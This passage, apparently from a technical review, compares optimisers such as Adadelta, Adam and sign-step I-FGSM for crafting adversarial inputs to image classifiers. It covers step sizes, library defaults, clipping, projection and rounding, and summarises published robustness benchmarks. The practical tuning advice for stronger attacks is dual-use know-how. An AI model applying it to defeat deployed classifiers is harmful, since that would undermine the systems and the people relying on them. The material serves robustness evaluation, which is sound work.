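Newton's method, which divides the first derivative by the second, does get the units right: "per grey level" divided by "per grey level squared" gives grey levels. The second derivatives are too expensive to compute for a large network. Zeiler therefore rearranged Newton's formula for a single component:

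Δ = g / h, so 1/h = Δ / g

where h is the second derivative. He then estimated Δ and g on the right by the root mean squares of past changes and past gradients. The current change isn't known yet, so the numerator uses changes up to the previous step, on the assumption that the curvature varies smoothly. The estimate of 1/h is always positive, which ensures that the update follows the sign of the current gradient.

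Rescaling the data can change how much of the input range a step covers. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every derivative is 255 times smaller and the range is 255 times larger. With α unchanged, a plain gradient step covers 65,025 times less of the range, and an AdaGrad or sign step covers 255 times less. An Adadelta step would cover the same fraction of the range as before if κ were zero.

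But κ cannot be zero, because D starts at 0 and the search would never move. The first change is

Δ₁ = g₁ · √κ / √((1 − ρ)g₁² + κ)

When the derivative is large, the κ in the denominator has little effect, and the size of the change is about √(κ/(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.95 and κ = 10⁻⁶, the settings Zeiler used in one of his MNIST experiments, this is 0.001/√0.05 ≈ 0.0045. As in I-FGSM, the size of the change doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, and κ plays the role of the step size.

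### Adadelta on the three-input classifier

At the seed, the derivatives for a, b and c have sizes 0.846, 0.0846 and 0.00846. With Zeiler's settings, the first changes are 0.0045 for a and b and 0.0040 for c. The change for c is smaller because its derivative is not far above 0.0045, the level at which κ and the gradient contribute equally to the denominator.

Continuing the calculation, with a fresh gradient at each step, gives:

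| Step | Change in a at this step | Total change in a | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.004 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.0049 | 0.047 | 0.206 |
| 20 | 0.0053 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| 27 | 0.0055 | 0.136 | 0.008 |
| 28 | 0.0056 | 0.142 | −0.004 |

With Adadelta, the label changes on the 28th step, compared with the third for I-FGSM with α = 0.05. By the 28th step, b has moved as far as a, and c has moved by about 0.125, so Adadelta spreads the change over weak and strong components almost as evenly as the sign rule.

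The steps grow slowly because each depends on the size of those before it, and the first was tiny. The ratio of the current gradient to the root of the average squared gradient cannot exceed 1/√(1 − ρ), or 4.5 for ρ = 0.95. Zeiler presents the delay in the numerator as a strength, because a sudden large gradient raises the denominator at once, which prevents a huge jump. In a short search, the same delay keeps the steps from growing to a useful size.

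The choice of κ matters more in a short attack than in his training experiments. After six passes through the MNIST training images, a network's test error with Adadelta stayed between 1.83% and 2.59% for every combination of three values of ρ and values of κ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². With plain gradient descent, it ranged from 2.26% to 58.10% as the learning rate varied from 1 to 0.0001. Six passes amount to thousands of updates, which gives the average of past changes time to adjust. Over the same range of κ with ρ = 0.95, the first step for a large gradient varies from about 0.00045 to 0.45. With the smallest κ, an attack of ten steps would hardly change the image, while with the largest, the first step would already exceed most budgets.

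### Pixels from 0 to 255

With Zeiler's settings and pixels from 0 to 255, Adadelta's first step is at most 0.0045 grey levels. Even if the gradient is constant and large, it takes about 1,900 steps to move a pixel by 16 levels, the budget in Kurakin and colleagues' main comparison of printed images. With pixels from 0 to 1, it takes 14 steps to move a pixel by the same share of the range under such a gradient. I-FGSM with a step of one grey level needs 16 steps to move a pixel by 16 levels.

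The gradient is usually not large on this scale. If the three inputs of the classifier run from 0 to 255 and the model divides them by 255 internally, the derivative for a falls from 0.846 to 0.0033, below the 0.0045 at which κ starts to dominate. The first changes are then 0.0027 grey levels for a, 0.00033 for b and 0.000033 for c. The ratios between these changes are close to those between the raw gradients, so the rescaling has also removed Adadelta's main advantage for this task.

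When both averages are much smaller than κ, the two square roots in the formula cancel and the update is Δ = g, a plain gradient step with a step size of 1. Zeiler observed this late in training, where it was harmless because the small gradients made the updates shrink smoothly. In the rescaled example, the square roots cancel from the start for b and c. The classifier changes its label only after about 11,000 steps. By then a has moved by 39 grey levels, or 0.153 of its range, the same distance as with a raw gradient step.

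The units argument does not hold for κ. Adadelta uses the same κ in the numerator, where it has the units of a squared change, and in the denominator, where it has the units of a squared gradient. Reproducing the 0-to-1 search on the 0-to-255 scale would require multiplying the numerator's κ by 65,025 and dividing the denominator's κ by the same number. It is simpler to keep the searched input between 0 and 1 and convert it to grey levels inside the model. With I-FGSM, multiplying α by 255 is enough.

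### Adam

Adam combines RMSProp's average of squared gradients with an average of the gradients themselves, and corrects both for starting at zero. As Kingma and Ba define it, apart from the change of sign, the update is:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

x ← x + α · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + κ)

where m̂_t = m_t/(1 − β₁^t) and v̂_t = v_t/(1 − β₂^t)

The average m, called momentum in other methods, sets the direction, and v sets the scale. Kingma and Ba suggest α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and κ = 10⁻⁸. With these decay rates, m averages over roughly the last ten gradients and v over roughly the last thousand.

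The corrections remove the fault that makes RMSProp's first steps too large. If the gradient has been constant for t steps, m_t equals (1 − β₁^t) times that gradient, so dividing by 1 − β₁^t recovers it exactly. At the first step, m₁ is 0.1g₁ and v₁ is 0.001g₁². After correction they are g₁ and g₁², and the change is

α · g₁ / (|g₁| + κ) ≈ α · sign(g₁)

Adam's first step is therefore an I-FGSM step. In an example in TensorFlow's documentation, a learning rate of 0.1 takes a variable from 10 to 9.9, although the derivative at that point is 10. Without the two bias corrections, the first step would be about 3.2α.

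On the three-input classifier, Adam's later steps hardly differ from I-FGSM's either, because the gradient never changes sign and grows only slowly. With α = 0.05, the label changes on the third step with both methods, at a score of −0.0235 for Adam and −0.0230 for I-FGSM. Adam's second and third steps are slightly longer than 0.05 because the gradient grows as the score falls, and m gives more weight to the latest gradients than v does.

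Adam also includes the other rules as special cases. With both decay rates set to 0 and a negligible κ, it takes a sign step at every iteration. Kingma and Ba show that Adam becomes AdaGrad when β₁ = 0, β₂ approaches 1 and α shrinks as 1/√t.

### When gradients change sign

Adam and I-FGSM differ once a component's gradients disagree. Suppose that they are +1, −1 and +1. The sign rule moves the component by α, −α and α. Every squared gradient is 1, so v̂ stays at 1 and Adam's steps depend only on m̂:

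| Step | Gradient | m | 1 − β₁^t | Adam's step | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | α | α |
| 2 | −1 | −0.01 | 0.19 | −0.053α | −α |
| 3 | +1 | 0.091 | 0.271 | 0.336α | α |

If the gradient signs keep alternating, Adam's steps settle at about 0.053α in each direction. Kingma and Ba call m̂/√v̂ a signal-to-noise ratio because its size is near 1 when recent gradients agree and near 0 when they cancel out. Much of the disagreement in training comes from using a different sample of the data at each step, whereas in an attack on a fixed network it normally arises only because the input has moved.

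This lets Adam make progress on the two-variable function that Karimireddy and colleagues built as a counterexample to the sign rule. When c = 0.5, sign steps never bring the function below 1.0. Starting from (1.03, 0.97) with α = 0.1, Adam's first step is the same as the sign step. But the average m retains the small downward push common to both variables, so the second step lowers both. The function reaches 0.98 on the third step.

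The same average can make the search overshoot. In the one-variable example with α = 0.05, Adam moves from 0 to 0.050 and then to 0.092, past the peak at 0.07. The derivative is now negative, but m is still positive because the first gradient was large, so the search continues to 0.115 before turning. It then swings back to 0.039 and out again to 0.091. These swings shrink, unlike I-FGSM's, but they take many steps to die out, whereas AdaGrad was within 0.002 of the peak after three steps. An attack of ten or twenty steps with the default β₁ may therefore end while Adam is still overshooting, so it makes sense to keep the best input found during the attack.

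An input component can have no gradient at first and acquire one as the search proceeds, because many networks contain units with a slope of exactly zero over part of their range. If the first nonzero derivative comes at step 10, I-FGSM moves the component by α and Adam by only 0.48α. If it comes much later, Adam takes a larger step than usual. Kingma and Ba give an upper limit on the step of (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times α, or 3.2α with the default decay rates, but a component gets near this limit only after thousands of steps without a gradient.

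Kingma and Ba published a proof that Adam converges on convex problems with decreasing step sizes, but *The Power of Decaying Steps*, by Tao and colleagues, recounts that later work found an error in it. When v falls, a component's effective step size can grow again, which violates an assumption of the standard proofs. A variant called AMSGrad restores the guarantee by dividing by the largest v so far. Neural networks aren't convex, so neither result guarantees that an attack will find the worst input.

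### Very small gradients

The sign rule takes a full step for any nonzero derivative, however small. Adam's first step has size α|g|/(|g| + κ), which is half the full size when |g| equals κ and shrinks in proportion to |g| below that. Neural network libraries place κ differently in the formula, so the steps begin to shrink at different values of |g|.

PyTorch's *Adam* follows the formula above, with κ = 10⁻⁸. Keras uses a shortcut that Kingma and Ba also give, adding a constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, to the uncorrected √v. At step t, this is equivalent to κ = 10⁻⁷/√(1 − β₂^t) in the ordinary formula, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at the first step and 10⁻⁶ at the tenth. The constant therefore begins to shrink the first step at gradients about 300 times larger in Keras than in PyTorch.

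The table gives the size of the first step for several gradients. Adadelta has no α, so its column shows the actual change with Zeiler's settings.

| Size of gradient | I-FGSM | Adam, PyTorch | Adam, Keras | Adadelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | α | α | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | α | α | α | 0.0041 |
| 0.0001 | α | α | 0.97α | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | α | 0.99α | 0.24α | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁸ | α | 0.5α | 0.003α | 10⁻⁸ |

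Gradients this small arise when the three-input classifier is very confident. At a score of 10, the derivatives for a, b and c are about 9 × 10⁻⁵, 9 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁷. PyTorch's Adam still moves all three inputs by almost α. Keras's Adam moves them by 0.97α, 0.74α and 0.22α. Adadelta barely moves any of them.

A full step is useful in this situation because the gradient still points towards the boundary, but a full step near a peak causes oscillation. The size of the current derivative is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Adam's running average of squared gradients, v̂, can help. Near a peak, v̂ is still high because the earlier gradients were larger, and this makes the step smaller.

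Settings copied from training can make the problem worse. According to TensorFlow's documentation, 10⁻⁷ may be a poor default for ε in general, and 1.0 or 0.1 works well for training an Inception network on ImageNet. With ε = 0.1, the first step on the three-input classifier at its original seed would be 0.21α for a, 0.026α for b and 0.0027α for c, roughly in proportion to the raw gradient.

### Default settings

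The default settings in PyTorch and Keras do not suit a short search over inputs, and their defaults for Adadelta differ greatly. Both libraries multiply Adadelta's change by a learning rate, which Zeiler's original method does not have. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adadelta* sets this rate to 1.0, which has no effect. Keras' *Adadelta* sets it to 0.001, although its documentation recommends 1.0 to match the original method. The last column of the table below shows the first change for a large gradient.

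| Rule | Learning rate | Decay rates | κ | First change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adadelta, Zeiler's MNIST settings | none | 0.95 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0045 |
| Adadelta, PyTorch | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0032 |
| Adadelta, Keras | 0.001 | 0.95 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000014 |
| Adam, PyTorch | 0.001 | 0.9, 0.999 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |
| Adam, Keras | 0.001 | 0.9, 0.999 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |

With PyTorch's defaults, Adadelta needs about 37 steps on the three-input classifier instead of 28. With Keras' defaults, a hundred steps would change the input a by less than 0.0002, a small fraction of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Someone who tried this might conclude that Adadelta cannot attack the model, although the learning rate causes the small change. A paper that reports an attack with "default Adadelta" should therefore also name the library.

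With its default step size of 0.001, Adam would take about 140 steps to change the label of the same input. Fleuret's "paper towel" search uses 0.1, a hundred times the default, but it has no budget and has to build a whole picture from random noise. Adam moves a component by roughly α per step as long as its gradients are consistent, so the step size for an attack with a small budget can be chosen as for I-FGSM, where α times the number of steps should be at least the budget. If the pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, multiplying α by 255 produces the same search, provided that the gradients, which are then 255 times smaller, remain well above κ.

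### Memory and time

Every rule needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per step, and these passes account for most of the cost. The arithmetic that turns the gradient into a step is slight by comparison. The adaptive rules also have to store their records between steps, each in an array of the same shape as the input:

| Rule | Extra arrays | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0 | none |
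| AdaGrad, RMSProp | 1 | squared gradients |
| Adadelta | 2 | squared gradients, squared changes |
| Adam | 2 | gradients, squared gradients |
| AMSGrad | 3 | as Adam, and the largest average so far |

Two extra arrays can take up a lot of memory when training a large network, because each holds a number for every weight. A search over inputs needs far less memory, because each array holds a number for every input component instead. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 components, so one array takes about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes per number.

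*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* measured the difference on ResNet-34, an image classifier, with batches of 50 such images and ten iterations. I-FGSM took 20.7 seconds and used at most 3,151 megabytes of graphics memory, while AdaGrad took 23.5 seconds and used at most 3,237 megabytes. The extra 86 megabytes, an increase of under 3%, is about the size of three arrays for the whole batch. AdaGrad keeps only one such array between steps, so the other two are presumably temporary.

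The paper concludes that adaptive scaling adds almost no computational overhead. This conclusion is fair for memory, but AdaGrad's running time was 14% longer. Part of this increase may be noise, since an adaptive version of NCS, a much slower attack, ran 3% faster than the original. On a larger network, each pass would take longer but the update arithmetic would stay the same, so the relative overhead should fall. The number of steps affects running time far more, since 28 steps of Adadelta require more than nine times as many passes as three steps of I-FGSM.

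## Keeping the changed input within its limits

The update formulas for Adadelta and Adam do not by themselves keep the input within its budget or its valid range. I-FGSM stays within the budget if α = ε/T for T steps.

The same setting does not keep Adam within the budget. On the three-input classifier with a budget of 0.15, three Adam steps with α = 0.05 move each component by 0.1502, because the second and third steps are slightly longer than α. This excess is tiny, but RMSProp's first step with β = 0.9 is 3.2α. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* therefore states that attacks with a separate adaptive step for each component must use projection.

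AdaGrad is an exception because it doesn't need projection to stay within ε if α = ε/T. Its denominator always includes the current derivative in full, so no step exceeds α and T steps can't add up to more than ε. This setting isn't much use, though, because ten steps with a constant gradient change a component by only about half of ε. In practice AdaGrad needs a larger α, and then it needs projection too.

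### Projection onto a box and a ball

Under an L-infinity budget, each component has its own permitted interval, and together the intervals form a box. If the seed is (0.2, 0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.25, the intervals are 0 to 0.45 for a and 0.25 to 0.75 for b and c. If a step then takes the classifier's input to (−0.06, 0.80, 0.35), projection clips each component to its interval and returns (0, 0.75, 0.35). Component a is raised to the bottom of the valid range, b is lowered to the most the budget allows, and c is unchanged because it was already within its interval. No permitted point is nearer to the unclipped input, because the squared distance is a sum with one term per component, and clipping makes each term as small as possible.

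An L2 budget permits a ball around the seed. If the change δ is longer than ε, projection shortens it:

δ ← δ · ε/‖δ‖

For example, the change (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) has a length of 0.3. With ε = 0.15, projection halves every component, giving (−0.1, 0.05, −0.1). A box with the same ε would give (−0.15, 0.1, −0.15), which leaves the second component unchanged but alters the direction of the change.

Limiting the change to an L2 ball doesn't guarantee that the pixels stay in their valid range. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) rescales the change and then clips the pixels to between 0 and 1. The result meets both limits, but it isn't always the closest permitted point to the input before rescaling. For example, suppose two pixels start at 0.1 and 0.5, the change is (−0.3, 0.4), and the maximum length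 is 0.25. Rescaling gives (−0.15, 0.2), and clipping the first pixel at 0 leaves (−0.1, 0.2), which has a length of 0.224. The closest permitted change is (−0.1, 0.229), which has a length of 0.25.

An attack can enforce further limits in the same way. After every step, the attack in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) clips each pixel's change to that pixel's own cap, clips the image to its valid range, and projects onto a ball in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Each operation only moves components back towards their seed values, so a later one cannot break a limit that an earlier one restored.

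### Clipping and Adam's stored averages

Clipping changes the input but not the values the optimiser has stored from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warn that clipping can therefore work poorly with update rules that use momentum.

Suppose a component has a budget of 0.15, α is 0.05, and the derivative is +1 for the first ten steps and −1 after that. I-FGSM and Adam both reach the upper limit on step 3 and stay there through step 10. I-FGSM moves back by 0.05 on step 11 and reaches the opposite limit on step 16. Adam's average m is 0.65 after ten steps and falls below zero only after five negative derivatives. Steps 11 to 14 would therefore still push the component past the upper limit, and clipping cancels them. By the end of a twenty-step attack, Adam has moved the component back by only 0.084.

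Without clipping, Adam would take just as long to reverse a component's direction after its derivative changed sign, and the component would move further out in the meantime. Momentum causes the delay, and clipping stops some of the steps from changing that component. AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adadelta follow the sign of the current derivative, so they reverse at once. Adadelta has a milder problem than Adam's. If the code records each change before clipping, Adadelta's average of past changes includes movements that never happened.

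A simple fix is to set m to zero for any component at its limit when the derivative turns inwards. In the example, the eleventh step would then move inwards by 0.15α, or by a full α if the code also resets v and the step count. This calculation covers only one component, so it gives little indication of how much a real attack would gain.

Restarting also clears the running averages. Carlini and Wagner start several runs from random points no farther from the seed than the nearest adversarial example found so far, to escape poor local optima. Restarts could help for that reason alone, so an improvement would not show that the old averages had been the problem.

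*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao et al.) writes Adam with a weighted projection, which finds the nearest permitted point after weighting each component's distance by Adam's scaling. Convergence proofs use this form. The paper considers only L-infinity budgets, which define a box. The weighting makes no difference there, because each component's nearest permitted value is the same whatever its weight. It would change the result for an L2 ball, but would still leave m unchanged.

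In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a different remedy, though with plain gradient steps instead of Adam. Their method stores an unclipped change and clips a copy of it whenever the model evaluates the input. It then uses the gradient at the clipped input to update the unclipped change. They argue that clipping the stored change at every step discards information about the size of the gradients.

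Yang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, using a budget of 8/255 and seven steps. Accuracy fell to 44.5% with clipped raw-gradient steps, 43.2% with sign steps and 42.9% with the unclipped record. The unclipped record's largest gain in their main comparison came on another CIFAR-10 network at twice the budget, where accuracy fell to 13.4%, compared with 19.1% for clipped raw-gradient steps and 14.2% for sign steps. On several other networks, the three methods differed by less than half a percentage point. Yang and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each method, so a poor setting is unlikely to explain the differences.

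A disadvantage of the unclipped record is that the clipped input responds late when the steps reverse direction. After ten outward steps of 0.05, the record is at 0.5. If the limit is 0.15, the first seven steps back leave the clipped input unchanged. Combining the unclipped record with Adam would add this delay to the one from momentum.

### The tanh change of variables

Carlini and Wagner removed the need for clipping by searching over a different variable. For each pixel x_i they introduce an unrestricted number w_i and set

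x_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x_i lies between 0 and 1. Adam can change w freely because every value of w gives a valid image. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to w_i is the derivative with respect to x_i times 2x_i(1 − x_i).

That factor makes the effect of a step depend on the pixel's brightness. Raising w by 0.1 moves a pixel at 0.5 to 0.550, but a pixel at 0.01 only to 0.012. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner scale the function slightly to avoid this.

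"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares the tanh method with two others. Ordinary projection clips the pixels after each step. The other method puts the clipping inside the objective, so the search differentiates through it. Once a pixel has gone past its limit, its derivative is zero, so the search has no gradient to move it back, even when that would help. The table gives the average L2 size of the successful changes on MNIST, using Adam and the best of the paper's seven objectives. All three methods succeeded on every image.

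| Target label | tanh | Clipping inside the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest for each image | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Projection worked as well as tanh, despite the warning about momentum. Each search ran for 10,000 steps and projected only onto the valid range, so a delay of a few steps would have made little difference. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that use Adam, clip the change to a tight limit, and stop after ten or twenty steps.

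Carlini and Wagner use the tanh formula to keep each pixel in the valid range from 0 to 1, and they control the size of the change with a penalty rather than a budget. The formula could also enforce an L-infinity budget if its output were scaled to each pixel's own minimum and maximum allowed values instead of to 0 and 1.

### A penalty or a fixed budget

Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, using a penalty:

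minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x₀ + δ)

where f is zero or less exactly when the model assigns the chosen label, and c sets how much the label matters compared with the size of the change. Their best f is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score, or zero if it doesn't.

On the three-input classifier, f is the score s when s is positive and zero otherwise. With c = 0.1, the best compromise leaves the score at 0.108, so the label does not change. The label changes once c reaches about 0.153, with a change to the input of length 0.154. In exact arithmetic any larger c gives the same answer, but in a gradient search the result can depend on how large c is. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. They explain that when c is large, the early steps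 move quickly towards the new label without limiting the distance.

They therefore search for the smallest c that works. In the comparison above, this took 20 rounds of up to 10,000 Adam steps each, or up to 200,000 gradient computations per attack. No single value suits every image. Rony and colleagues found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536.

The choice of f affects this too. With the usual classification loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large at the end. The difference between class scores changes much more evenly between the two images.

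An L-infinity penalty needs another adjustment because the norm depends only on the largest component of the change. A gradient step shrinks that component but lets the next largest grow, so the search can oscillate between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every component that exceeds a threshold, and reduce the threshold by 10% whenever all components are below it.

Rony and colleagues point out that finding the worst change within a fixed budget is easier than finding the smallest change, because projection can enforce all of the first problem's limits. The second problem includes a limit on the model's prediction, which no simple projection can enforce. Their attack avoids the constant c by enlarging or shrinking an L2 budget by 5% at each step.

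A fixed-budget search keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it often ends well past the decision boundary. A smallest-change search ends as close to the boundary as possible, so even a slight disturbance afterwards may restore the original label.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

Saving a changed input as an 8-bit image disturbs it, because each pixel is rounded to a whole grey level. The smallest L2 change takes the three-input classifier to about (0.0466, 0.5153, 0.4985), where the score is zero and the label has just changed. In grey levels this is (11.87, 131.41, 127.11). Rounding gives (12, 131, 127), which raises the score to 0.0013 and changes the label back.

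With a budget of 0.15, I-FGSM reached the point (0.05, 0.65, 0.35), which still succeeds after rounding, with a score of −0.021. However, rounding moves b from 0.65 to 0.651, so its change slightly exceeds the budget. Using whole grey levels for both the seed and the budget avoids this.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published tools and counted how many of their results still fooled the model as whole-number images. Rounding reduced the success of 14 of them. Some examples:

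| Tool | Images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' attack | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| DeepXplore | ImageNet | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| I-FGSM | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |

I-FGSM lost nothing because each of its steps was a whole number of grey levels. FGSM's small loss disappeared when Bu and colleagues replaced 0.3 (76.5 grey levels) with 76/255 (76 grey levels). The table does not rank the attacks fairly because the tools ran on different models and images, but each loss is measured against the same tool's own result.

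Carlini and Wagner had written that rounding degrades their examples only slightly. Image size probably explains much of the disagreement. With random target labels, their changes to MNIST images had an average L2 norm of 1.76, or about 16 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly over 784 pixels. On ImageNet the average was 0.96, or about 0.47 levels per component if spread evenly over 268,203 components. Rounding to the nearest whole number erases any change smaller than half a level.

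They also had a repair step that changes one pixel at a time by whole levels until the attack works again, and they report that it never failed. The tool that Bu and colleagues ran presumably did not include this step. Rony and colleagues instead round the image in every iteration, so their search tests the same image it would save.

### Categories and text

Rounding works for pixels because neighbouring values mean nearly the same thing. A categorical field, such as a loan applicant's type of employment, has no values in between. Models usually represent it by a list of zeros with a single 1, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first of three types. A search can relax the problem by treating these entries as continuous, then map the result back to the category with the largest entry. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) maps back to (1, 0, 0). The field stays the same until another entry becomes larger than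 the first, and then it switches to another category. Only the mapped input counts as a test case, so the search has to run the model on it again. Fairness tests on tables of personal data often face this problem.

A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. Gradients exist for those numbers but not for the tokens. A search can change the numbers and then substitute the nearest real token, or it can use the gradient to suggest replacement tokens to test. Either way, the smallest possible change is a whole token, which may change the sentence's meaning and therefore the correct answer.

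## Which optimiser fools the model it was run on

In the best-matched published tests, well-tuned sign steps and Adam differ only slightly in how well they fool the model whose gradients they use. The loss, the step schedule and the number of steps often matter more. There seems to be no such test for Adadelta.

Most of these tests report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the model still labels correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. A test isolates the effect of the optimiser only if the model, images, loss, budget, starting points and number of gradient computations stay the same, and each optimiser has a step size that suits it. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

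### Equal quality, different speed

Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam as solvers for their smallest-change attack. All three found solutions of identical quality, but Adam converged substantially faster. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of the best result in the first 1,000 of its 10,000 steps. They give no such figure for the other two solvers, so how much faster Adam was is unknown. The equal quality isn't surprising, because runs this long give a slower solver time to reach the same result.

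The choice of optimiser can matter more when the attack's objective is more complicated. *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (2021) adds a measure of visible distortion to the objective, and reports that gradient descent hardly converged, with or without momentum, while Adam converged better and faster. This is weak evidence about ordinary attacks, whose objectives are simpler.

In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the objective mattered far more than the solver. Their best objective uses the gap between class scores, and another uses the same gap between probabilities. With Adam, the tanh formula and the hardest target label for each MNIST image, the probability version succeeded on 18% of images and the score version on 100%. A confident model's probabilities barely change when its scores change slightly.

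The same attack defeated defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found an adversarial example for every image they tried on the distilled networks. Their attack differed from the earlier ones in its objective and its handling of pixel limits as well as its optimiser, so this result isn't a good reason to choose Adam, though it is sometimes used as one.

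### Adam against sign steps

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) report that Adam consistently gave them a stronger attack than the sign of the gradient. They were testing a new way to train robust networks and wanted to lower the networks' accuracy as far as they could. Their attack takes an Adam step and then projects the change back onto an L-infinity budget.

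The untargeted version runs for 200 steps. The learning rate is 0.1 for the first 100 steps, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The attack repeats this from 20 random starting points and succeeds if any run fools the model. A multi-targeted version keeps the learning rate at 0.1 and searches separately for each wrong label. The sign baseline, called FGSM-20, takes 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget.

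The table shows the accuracy of Wide-ResNet-28-8 networks on CIFAR-10 under each attack, with a budget of 8/255. Each row except the last is a different method of robust training, and the local linearity method comes from the same paper as the table. The last row gives the number of gradient steps per image if no run stops early.

| Training method | FGSM-20 | Adam, untargeted | Adam, multi-targeted |
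|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| Local linearity | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| Gradient steps | 20 | 4,000 | 36,000 |

The untargeted Adam attack lowers accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points more than FGSM-20, but it uses 200 times as many gradient steps. Restarts alone could account for a gap of that size. Mądry and colleagues lowered accuracy by a further 2.8 points on one of their MNIST networks by keeping the best of 20 runs of an ordinary sign attack. The table therefore can't support the claim about Adam, and Qin and colleagues don't compare attacks that differ only in their update rule.

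The claim could be true at a learning rate of 0.1 but still be weak evidence about how Adam compares with a well-tuned sign method. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the budget is about 0.031, and a step of 0.1 is longer than the whole permitted interval of 0.063. Adam's first step then moves nearly every pixel to one of its limits, as a sign step of that size would. If a pixel's gradients then alternate in sign, the sign rule moves it from one limit to the other each time, while Adam's steps shrink to about 0.005, or a sixth of the budget. Adam should therefore perform much better at this learning rate, but someone using sign steps would choose a smaller step.

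The smaller learning rates later in the run have a similar effect. Qin and colleagues found them especially helpful where gradients were obfuscated, meaning that the loss changes so erratically around the image that the local gradient is unreliable.

For the network with ordinary adversarial training, moving from the untargeted to the multi-targeted attack, both of which use Adam, lowered accuracy by a further 5.2 points. Adversarial training ranked first among the defences under FGSM-20 but third under the stronger multi-targeted attack, so someone who had used only FGSM-20, which takes less computation, would have picked the wrong defence.

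### Raw gradients under a tight budget

Under an L-infinity budget, raw gradient steps have usually done worse than sign steps, and Yang and colleagues examined why. The table shows their seven-step attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, including their own method, the unclipped record.

| | Sign steps | Clipped raw gradient | Unclipped record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 1 step | 65.51% | 58.74% | 55.65% |
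| Accuracy after 3 steps | 46.74% | 46.70% | 45.14% |
| Accuracy after 7 steps | 43.19% | 44.54% | 42.88% |
| Pixels at their limit after 7 steps | 86.9% | 59.1% | 70.6% |

The clipped raw gradient starts ahead of the sign rule and then stalls. Pixels with large derivatives reach their limits early and can't be pushed further, while many pixels with small derivatives stay close to their original values. The weak input c in the three-input classifier had the same problem, which here affects thousands of pixels.

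Yang and colleagues support this account with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. It gives an upper bound on how much a step can raise the loss, and the bound grows with the distance the step moves the clipped input. They conclude that sign steps do better because they keep moving more pixels. The theorem is consistent with this but does not prove it, since a higher bound does not guarantee a larger rise in the loss. Their own method contradicts the simplest version of the idea, since it beats the sign rule with fewer pixels at their limits. They credit its success to the gradient sizes that clipping would discard.

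The unclipped record gives consistent but small gains over sign steps. Across 19 combinations of network and budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a 100-class version of CIFAR-10) and ImageNet, it left accuracy lower than sign steps did in 17 and equal in two. The median gain was 0.33 percentage points and the largest was 1.15, on an ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255. Even the clipped raw gradient beat sign steps in four of the 19.

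This comparison nearly isolates the update rule. The three attacks had the same loss, budget and number of steps, and each used a step size chosen by grid search. The sign attack started at random points and the other two at the seed, but this hardly affected the final accuracy. On the network in the table, sign steps left 43.20% accuracy from random starts and 43.27% from the seed. The early lead of the raw-gradient methods is harder to interpret, because a random start can put a pixel on the wrong side of its seed value.

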